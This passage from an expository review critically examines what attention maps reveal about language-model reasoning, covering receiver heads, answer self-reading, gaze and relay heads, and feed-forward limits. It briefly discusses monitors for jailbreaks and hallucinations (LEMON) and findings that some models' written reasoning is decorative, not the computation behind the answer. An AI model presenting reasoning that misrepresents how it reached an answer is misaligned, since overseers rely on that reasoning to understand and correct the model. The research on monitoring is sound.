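In the model's second layer, one query piece and one key piece together produced attention to recent tokens in several heads. Both pieces were active on more than 96 per cent of tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no comparable effect. The same query piece also combined with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks to produce attention to those tokens, at distances that varied between heads.

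This is good evidence that heads share computations, but it does not quite meet the standard of Luger and colleagues, who want a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head. In this model, one head gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, so an ordinary attention map shows part of the behaviour. The heads also seem to copy different information from the recent tokens, which suggests a division of labour more than a hidden joint operation.

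The last obstacle is that even the right unit may be too complex to describe simply. A feature in a transcoder writes one direction with varying strength, so people can often describe it with a short label. An induction head has to write "Sally" after reading "Sally" and a line break after reading a line break, which takes many directions. Its QK circuit may need many directions too. Luger and colleagues think that units with two to six directions might be manageable, but some units might need nearly as many directions as the head has. The answer-selection head could be one of these.

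Existing methods mostly avoid this by learning units that each write one direction. He and colleagues present the results as cleaner and finer-grained versions of known behaviours such as induction. Luger and colleagues see a drawback in splitting a behaviour that makes sense as a whole, such as copying any repeated word, into many pieces. They suggest trying the methods on a few early-layer heads that people can already interpret, where the pieces would be easier to judge.

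### Use of HeadVis outside Anthropic

The public library Neuronpedia has made HeadVis much easier to use. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. They demonstrated the tool by finding a head in Qwen3.5-0.8B that copies the repeated name of a beetle species. Llama 3.3 70B, among the largest models covered, has 5,120 heads. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* lets users rank these heads by induction score, attention to the previous token, attention to the current token, and entropy.

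These rankings help most with behaviours that researchers already know how to measure. Researchers would quickly find a literal induction head with them, but no metric on the list corresponds to answer selection or same-set suppression. Luger and colleagues knew of the line-width and answer-selection heads in Haiku from earlier research.

Neuronpedia developed its version with Anthropic, so it is not an independent test. Outside researchers do not yet seem to have published studies using HeadVis or criticism of it. A useful test would be to give several investigators the same head and compare their descriptions, or ask them to predict its attention on new sentences. Such checks matter because, in the year test, a description that fitted the examples was still wrong for 13 of the thousand years it seemed to cover.

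Luger and colleagues expected the field to make progress on the four obstacles now that it had concrete examples. Anthropic may do less of this work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year its interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with AI safety within about 18 months, including ways to monitor computation that models don't write down.

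## What attention shows while a model reasons

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace is often more than a hundred sentences long. Each new token can attend to everything earlier in the trace, so attention maps look like a record of how the model used its working. People who read the maps this way may mean that attention shows which text the model is reading, that it predicts whether the answer will be right, or that it reveals the computation behind the answer. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the other two.

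### Sentences that later text returns to

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of a trace. They mainly studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller open model that DeepSeek trained on the output of R1. They chose ten maths problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

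For each of the model's 1,920 heads, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences. They then scored each sentence by the average attention it received from later sentences at least four away. Some heads spread this attention evenly, while others concentrate it on a few sentences. To tell them apart, Bogdan and colleagues used kurtosis, a measure of how far a few extreme values dominate a set of scores:

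$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{s_k-\bar s}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of sentence *k*, $\bar s$ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a trace has 100 sentences, each scoring 0 or 1. The kurtosis is 1 if half of them score 1, 8.1 if ten do, and 98 if only one does. The heads with the highest average kurtosis are called receiver heads. Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves the kurtosis unchanged, so a head that gives nearly all its weight to an attention sink could still be a receiver head if the remainder falls on a few sentences.

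Whether a head acts as a receiver head is fairly consistent across problems. The heads' kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their kurtosis on the other half. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs, although randomly chosen heads already reached 0.45.

Receiver heads attended more to sentences that state a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to sentences that carry out a calculation. In one trace, the model was asked how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each and got 20. It then converted the number to decimal, got 419,430, and found that this needs only 19 bits. After rechecking the arithmetic, it concluded that the leading zero does not count. The sentences that receiver heads attended to most divided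 the trace into roughly these stages.

Attention maps therefore show which sentences the model attends to as it writes later ones. Bogdan and colleagues used two other methods to test whether those sentences also influence what follows. In resampling, they let the model continue 100 times with a sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. They then compared the first set with the cases in the second where the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning. In the binary example, the decision to convert to decimal changed the final answer more than any other sentence. In masking, they stopped all heads from attending to a sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence.

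| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and masking | 0.19 |
| Resampling and masking | 0.20 |
| Resampling and masking, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

Receiver-head attention correlated positively with the resampling results in 18 of the 20 traces, so the link is probably real. But a correlation of 0.22 means that one ranking accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Some of the mismatch comes from the tests, whose results hardly agree with each other. Resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects through other sentences. Masking measures direct effects, but it puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training.

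Attention and resampling also give different results for sentences that check earlier work. Receiver heads attend more to these sentences, but resampling showed that they have relatively little effect on the final answer. A check that confirms the result would attract attention without changing the answer.

A sentence's position also affects its attention score. Attention weights sum to 1, so when a sentence comes late in the trace, the attention from the text after it is split among more earlier sentences, which tends to lower its score. That text is also closer to the sentence on average, which tends to raise the score because nearby text gets more attention. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects had produced their results, but their only correction was to ignore the nearest sentences.

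### Receiver heads put to the test

To test whether the model depends on its receiver heads, Bogdan and colleagues ablated them and ran the model 16 times on each of 32 maths problems. They compared the results with those from ablating other heads in the same layers. The intact model answered 64.1 per cent correctly.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
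|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Ablating 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Ablating receiver heads did significantly more damage than ablating the others only at 512 heads, more than a quarter of the model's total, when ablating either kind badly damaged the model. The significance test accounts for variation between problems but not between random choices of heads, which Kadir and Sonntag found can be large. In a few late layers, receiver heads were so common that the comparison set had to include some, so the true difference may be a little larger than the table shows.

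The evidence that reasoning training creates or sharpens these heads is mixed. Bogdan and colleagues gave the same traces to Qwen-14B, the base model without reasoning training. The sentences that attracted the most attention received up to 1.8 times as much in the reasoning model as in the base model. But the base model was processing text that another model had written, which could make its attention less focused whatever its training. They found no difference when they repeated the comparison with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though the preference for planning, doubt and checking also appeared in that model.

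### How answers follow the reasoning

After the trace, a reasoning model writes an answer for the user, which usually repeats the solution more tidily. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, examined how answer tokens attend to the trace in three distilled R1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On 100 maths problems per model, answer tokens attended substantially to the trace, though less than to earlier parts of the answer. The special markers around the trace received very little attention, so they probably do not store a summary of it.

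Most of the heads with the strongest attention from answer to trace were in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues call these reasoning-focus heads. In each model, the ten strongest overlapped little with the ten strongest induction heads or retrieval heads. On individual problems, their attention maps often show a diagonal line, because the heads attend to the start of the trace when the model begins the answer and move through the trace as the answer proceeds. The line often stops near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had finished one solution and begun to check it or try another. If the model solves the problem twice in the trace, two parallel lines can appear.

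The diagonal attention pattern is good evidence that the model attends to the matching parts of its earlier solution as it restates it. But any head that helps repeat a text in order would produce a diagonal, whether or not the text contains sound reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also used one of these heads to diagnose a mistake. The problem was to simplify 4(3*r*³ + 5*r* − 6) − 6(2*r*³ − *r*² + 4*r*) into the form A*r*² + B*r* + C. The right answer is 6*r*² − 4*r* − 24, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model left out the −24 after writing "C is 0" in its trace. Just before those words, the head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0*r*³ is 0 and can be ignored. They conclude that the model confused the missing *r*³ term with the constant.

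The trace suggests a simpler explanation. Before the remark about 0*r*³, the model had written the combined expression as 0*r*³ + 6*r*² − 4*r*, without the −24. "C is 0" is a correct reading of that expression, so the error must have occurred earlier, when the model combined the terms. The attention link may accurately show where the head was attending, but it directs the investigator to a plausible cause that came after the error. Zhang and colleagues did not test their explanation by changing the head's attention.

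Zhang and colleagues used patching to test whether answers depend on the reasoning trace. They asked the models simple questions in pairs, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does. Copying the vector at one decisive token of the reasoning from one run into the other moved the model up to about halfway from one answer to the other, so the answer draws on what the trace contains. However, the patch replaced the whole residual stream vector, so it does not show that the reasoning-focus heads carried the information. Zhang and colleagues infer that these heads were involved only because the effect passed from the trace to the answer in roughly the same layers as the heads.

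### The "preplan-and-anchor" rhythm

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, analysed attention at the level of single tokens. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction training, on school maths problems and sorted its heads by how far back they attend on average. They averaged the attention maps of the 30 per cent of heads with the shortest reach, did the same for the 30 per cent with the longest, and derived one measure from each average.

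$$\text{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a^{\text{local}}_{ts}\, \min(t-s,\, W), \qquad \text{FAI}_s = \text{average of } a^{\text{global}}_{ts} \text{ over later tokens } t$$

The first measure, windowed average attention distance, is the average distance back from token *t* to the tokens its local heads attend to, with distances over *W* tokens counted as *W*. With *W* set to 10, a token that gives all its attention to the previous token scores 1. One that gives 0.6 to the previous token and 0.4 to a token 50 places back scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. The second measure, future attention influence, is the average attention that token *s* receives in the global heads from later tokens within a set range.

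Li and colleagues describe a two-step pattern. At the start of a new phrase, the local heads attend further back, which the team calls preplanning. At the same token or soon after, the model generates an anchor, a token to which many later tokens attend. In 70 problems, peaks in future influence came at or just after peaks in attention distance 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent when the distance peaks were shuffled. Nearly half of the anchors therefore did not fit the pattern. The tokens with the most future influence also tended to be those that receiver heads attended to most, and the two sets of peaks coincided 60.8 per cent of the time, against 22.4 per cent expected by chance.

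Attention weight on the first token inflates a head's average attention distance, as it does in the surveys of attention, so the global group probably includes many heads that are mostly idle.

To test whether anchors steer the reasoning, Li and colleagues replaced a token with another to which the model assigned a high probability, then let the model continue. They measured the overlap in content words between the new and old continuations on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.534 after replacing high-influence tokens and 0.631 after replacing low-influence ones. Overlap was lower for the high-influence tokens in 87 per cent of the comparisons. They conclude that the attention measure reflects something that causally governs the model's planning.

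The experiment shows only that tokens receiving much attention from later tokens tend to be consequential, because it changed the words in the text and not the attention to them. By any measure, a number or the name of a method would be more consequential than the "way" in "by the way". Comparing tokens of the same type, or tokens about which the model was equally uncertain, would show whether attention reveals anything beyond these more obvious differences.

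### Predicting wrong answers

Attention may still be useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, studied this in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and two other small reasoning models. For each answer token *i*, they calculated the average position in the trace to which it attends, weighted by attention:

$$y_i = \sum_j t_j\, \tilde a_{ij}$$

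The position $t_j$ runs from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end, and the weights $\tilde a_{ij}$ are rescaled to sum to 1 over the trace. In correct solutions, the attention-weighted average of $t_j$ typically moved forward as the answer proceeded, much like the diagonals that Zhang and colleagues saw. Attention also kept returning to a few important places, such as the conditions of the problem and the conclusion. Chen and colleagues call this combination benign self-reading.

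Three people judged whether the pattern was present in the Llama model's solutions, first in 200 random ones and then in 50 correct and 50 incorrect ones. The table omits the three random solutions they disagreed on.

| Solutions | Correct, pattern present | Correct, pattern absent | Incorrect, pattern present | Incorrect, pattern absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 159 | 12 | 3 | 23 |
| Balanced | 48 | 2 | 4 | 46 |

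In the random sample, 98 per cent of solutions with the pattern were correct, compared with only 34 per cent of those without it. The second figure is more informative because the model got most of these problems right anyway. The absence of the pattern would be a useful warning sign, provided the annotators did not know which solutions were correct when they judged the maps.

The average position of attention does not show how attention is spread across the trace. An answer token that gives half its weight to the beginning and half to the end has the same average as one that attends only to the middle. Chen and colleagues therefore also score how much attention falls on sound and unsound steps, but they use other language models to label those steps. The labels already contain a judgement about the quality of the reasoning, so the success of the combined score would not show that attention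 alone predicts correctness.

Earlier work used attention to detect hallucinations, statements that the facts or the supplied text do not support. Lookback Lens, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how each head divides its attention between the supplied text and what the model has just written. A classifier uses these proportions to flag doubtful passages. The classifier has to learn which heads matter, and what it learns for one model does not carry over directly to another.

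*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, on the same hallucinated token. The Lookback Lens signal was clear in both models but at different heads. At head 13 of layer 30, it was close to its maximum in Llama-2-7B and almost absent in Mistral-7B. Across all 1,024 head positions, the two models' values had a correlation of 0.04.

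Part of this mismatch is unavoidable, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping head 3 with head 13, along with all their matrices, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Similar heads in two separately trained models therefore need not have the same number. The order of layers does affect behaviour, but layer 20 of a 32-layer model need not correspond to layer 20 of an 80-layer one.

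LEMON is a small neural network that processes attention maps without depending on how a model numbers its heads. Bar-Shalom and colleagues train it on labelled examples from some models and apply it to others without retraining. They tested it on detecting hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content. Across 16 models and six datasets, it outperformed the best alternative by up to 14 points of ROC-AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. It can give a score after every token and adds less than 8 per cent overhead to text generation.

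These results suggest that different models share attention patterns that accompany misbehaviour, even though the patterns appear in different heads. LEMON also receives the probability that the model gave to each token, so the evidence does not come from attention alone. Such a monitor can be useful even if no one knows what the patterns mean.

### Why a useful predictor need not be an explanation

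Orderly attention and correct answers can go together because the difficulty of the problem affects both. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. On the easy problems, it is right 95 per cent of the time and its attention is orderly 95 per cent of the time. On the hard problems, both figures are 20 per cent. Even if orderly attention has no connection with being right within each group, the two will be correlated across all 200 problems.

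| | Orderly attention | Right answers among these | Disorderly attention | Right answers among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 95 | 95% | 5 | 95% |
| Hard problems | 20 | 20% | 80 | 20% |
| All problems | 115 | 82% | 85 | 24% |

In the last row, orderly attention predicts correctness very well, but difficulty accounts for the whole association, so forcing the attention into order would not help with any of the problems. Comparing several attempts at the same problem is one way to check whether difficulty explains such an association. The 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues selected would suit this test because they include a right and a wrong attempt at each problem.

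Another difficulty with the self-reading pattern is that it appears late. By the time the model starts to write its answer, the trace usually contains a final result. If that result is wrong, disorderly attention during the answer did not cause the error. A trace full of false starts is harder to summarise in order. The length of the trace, or the number of times it contains "wait", might predict errors just as well.

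Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of the model's internal certainty. As evidence, they steer the models towards it. They average the models' internal vectors over correct solutions with good self-reading, subtract the average over incorrect solutions with poor self-reading, and add the difference to the model's vectors as it runs. This improved accuracy by up to 2.6 per cent. But the two groups differ in correctness as well as self-reading, and the method changes the vectors during both the reasoning and the answer, so the gain alone does not establish that better reading of the trace produced better answers.

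Attention can also be a useful training signal. In ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems, every token of a solution gets the same credit when the final answer is right. Li and colleagues gave 1.5 times the usual credit to anchors and preplanning tokens. On a number puzzle, Qwen3-4B-Base then reached 63.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 52.6 with equal credit, 55.0 with extra credit for random tokens and 57.7 with extra credit for tokens about which the model was uncertain. On five maths benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base improved from an average of 39.4 to 43.2. The comparison with uncertain tokens suggests that attention can identify tokens worth training on that uncertainty, a simpler measure, misses, but it doesn't show what the model computes at those tokens.

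The same caution applies to signals in a model's internal vectors. For example, Jain and colleagues removed the directions for flattery in Gemma-2-9B-it with little effect on the output.

### Whether the answer needs the written steps

People who claim that attention reveals a model's computation often assume that the sentences in its reasoning trace are the steps of that computation and that attention shows how they connect. In 2023, Hou and colleagues used attention patterns to reconstruct a model's reasoning tree, a diagram of which statements lead to which conclusions. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a precursor of their own analysis. If a tree can be recovered from attention, the patterns contain information about which statements belong together. But a model could attend to related statements and still reach its conclusion in some other way.

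Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested whether the answers of 16 large models depend on the written steps at all. They used only the models' output, not measurements of attention, so they could include closed models such as GPT-5.4. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time to see whether the answer changed, presented each sentence alone to see whether it was enough to recover the answer, and shuffled the sentences. The table gives some of their results on school maths problems.

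| Model | Answer changes when one sentence is missing | One sentence alone recovers the answer | Answer changes when the order is shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 4.8% | 88.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 2.5% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% | 84% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 88.7% | 11.1% | 91% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that many leading models produce decorative reasoning, meaning steps that the answer does not need, while a few, including o4-mini, reason genuinely. If they are right about the decorative reasoning, a map of attention between its steps would show how the model reads those unneeded steps.

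However, a low figure in the first column is ambiguous. A trace that calculates 12 × 4 = 48 and then 48 + 5 = 53 still contains the answer after someone deletes the multiplication or shuffles the two lines. Written steps can be redundant, as heads can, so removing them one at a time may miss a dependence on the whole trace. Kimi-K2.5, for example, solved only 2 per cent of the maths problems when told to answer directly, compared with 96 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding, a third category in which reasoning helps but the individual steps are interchangeable.

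The high figures are also suspicious. When the task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, a single sentence of o4-mini's reasoning recovered its original answer only 1.6 per cent of the time, while guessing would recover it about half the time. So the model may often have given neither label in response to the altered prompts, in which case the test would measure how well it handles an odd prompt.

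Most of the main tests used 376 to 500 examples, but one model was tested on 98 film reviews, and several follow-up experiments used 100 examples. With 100 examples, a result of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points. In one such experiment, on invented tasks, Basu and Chakraborty report that individual steps matter more when evidence conflicts. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was 28 per cent with conflicting evidence and 18 per cent on step-by-step arithmetic, a difference barely distinguishable from chance in a sample of this size.

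A better test of whether attention reveals the computation would combine the two approaches in an open model. Researchers could record which steps the heads attend to, remove either those steps or others of the same kind, and compare the effects on the answer. The weak correlations that Bogdan and colleagues found between attention and their causal tests are the closest result so far.

### Steps that a search for gazing heads misses

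Attention is easier to interpret in models that describe images, because researchers know which part of the picture the answer requires. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. They scored all 1,152 heads by how much attention the last token of the question gave to the relevant panel. When the model describes a strip freely, the 100 highest-scoring heads, mostly in layers 20 to 28, also attend to the panel being described. When the description moves to the next panel, their attention shifts to it within a few tokens.

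Forcing these heads to attend to a chosen panel made the model describe that panel in 83.1 per cent of cases, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance. Doing the same with randomly picked other heads did not work. That comparison is convincing only if the random heads came from the same layers as the original heads, because Kadir and Sonntag found in the same model that random heads from suitable layers could redirect an answer as well as specifically selected heads.

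When Gandikota and Bau switched the target panel in the middle of a description, the model described the new panel but continued numbering its points in sequence. Gaze heads seem to control what the model reads from the picture, while a separate mechanism tracks the numbering.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced what happens before and after a model attends to part of an image. They used strips of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They copied internal vectors between runs with different pictures and questions, chosen so that each kind of information the vectors might carry would lead to a different letter as the answer.

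The model works out which panel to read while still processing the question. At the word "star", 16 binding heads match the requested shape to the picture and store its location. Copying their output from another run made the model answer with the letter at that run's location in 85.9 per cent of cases, compared with at most 0.1 per cent for random heads from the same layers. The heads' queries carried the requested shape, and their keys carried the layout of the picture. Replacing the queries of the eight most important heads changed which shape the model looked for in 81 per cent of cases.

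The answer begins several tokens later, after a colon. Another 16 heads, called relay heads, carry the location there, mostly by attending from the colon to the word "star". In one experiment, researchers replaced the values that these heads read and left their queries and keys alone. The relay heads' attention weights did not change, but the model's answer moved to the other location in 87.5 per cent of cases. A relay head's attention map shows a link to the word "star" whether the star is in the first panel or the last.

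Gaze heads read the letter from the chosen panel only after this. When the model has to name what is drawn in the panel, these heads supply a concept that does not depend on the language of the question. A few late-layer heads and the last feed-forward blocks then turn that concept into a word in the question's language.

A search for heads that attend to the right panel when the answer begins therefore finds the reading step. It misses the binding heads, which act at an earlier token; the relay heads, which attend to a word; and the choice of language. Gandikota and colleagues found that heads selected by causal effect were better at reading the chosen location than heads selected by where they attend.

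The plan is equally hard to see when several panels match. If the model has to list the letters in all the hearts, the vector at the comma after each letter records how far along the strip the model has got. Copying the comma's layer 20 vector from a run that had reached the fourth panel into another run made the second run continue with the first match after the fourth panel in 98.4 per cent of cases. An attention map can show that later tokens attend to the comma, but not that the comma's vector records which panel the model has reached.

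The researchers chose this simple task with artificial pictures so that each step would have a detectable effect. They report that the mechanism also holds for natural photographs and that its binding, relay and gaze heads appear in models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. A maths solution of 144 sentences has no such layout to check its attention maps against, so nobody knows how many similar steps those maps leave out.

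### What feed-forward blocks add

Feed-forward blocks have no attention weights, so their work leaves no trace in any map. They can nevertheless do things that a head with fixed weights cannot. Suppose a position has to record whether exactly one of two earlier statements is true. A head attends equally to both statements, whose values are 1 for true and 0 for false, and produces their average *h*. The feed-forward block then calculates

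$$\text{output} = \max(0,\, 2h) - 2\max(0,\, 2h-1).$$

| Statement A | Statement B | Attention weights | Head's output | Feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The attention map is identical in all four rows. It correctly shows that the model read both statements, but not the conclusion it reached. The head could not reach that conclusion alone with any fixed weights, because a weighted sum that rises when either statement becomes true cannot fall when both are true.

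Attention scores can compute some comparisons directly, as when concordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku compare a banana with a colour. But feed-forward blocks perform much of the computation, and late ones were the main source of the sign errors described earlier.

Some researchers look for reasoning in individual neurons, which attention maps do not display either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared people and 46 language models on everyday questions, such as what happens to a bowl of soup on the table when someone turns on the stove. People and models made similar mistakes. The researchers then altered the models' neurons and found that those sensitive to a question's particular content were more responsible for the human-like answers than those sensitive to its abstract structure. A map could show that the model attended to "soup", "table" and "stove",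 but those words matter whether the model relies on the question's content or its abstract structure.

Attention visualisation doesn't show the computation in a model's feed-forward blocks. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 48 layers, so these blocks run about 200,000 times over an average trace of 4,208 tokens.
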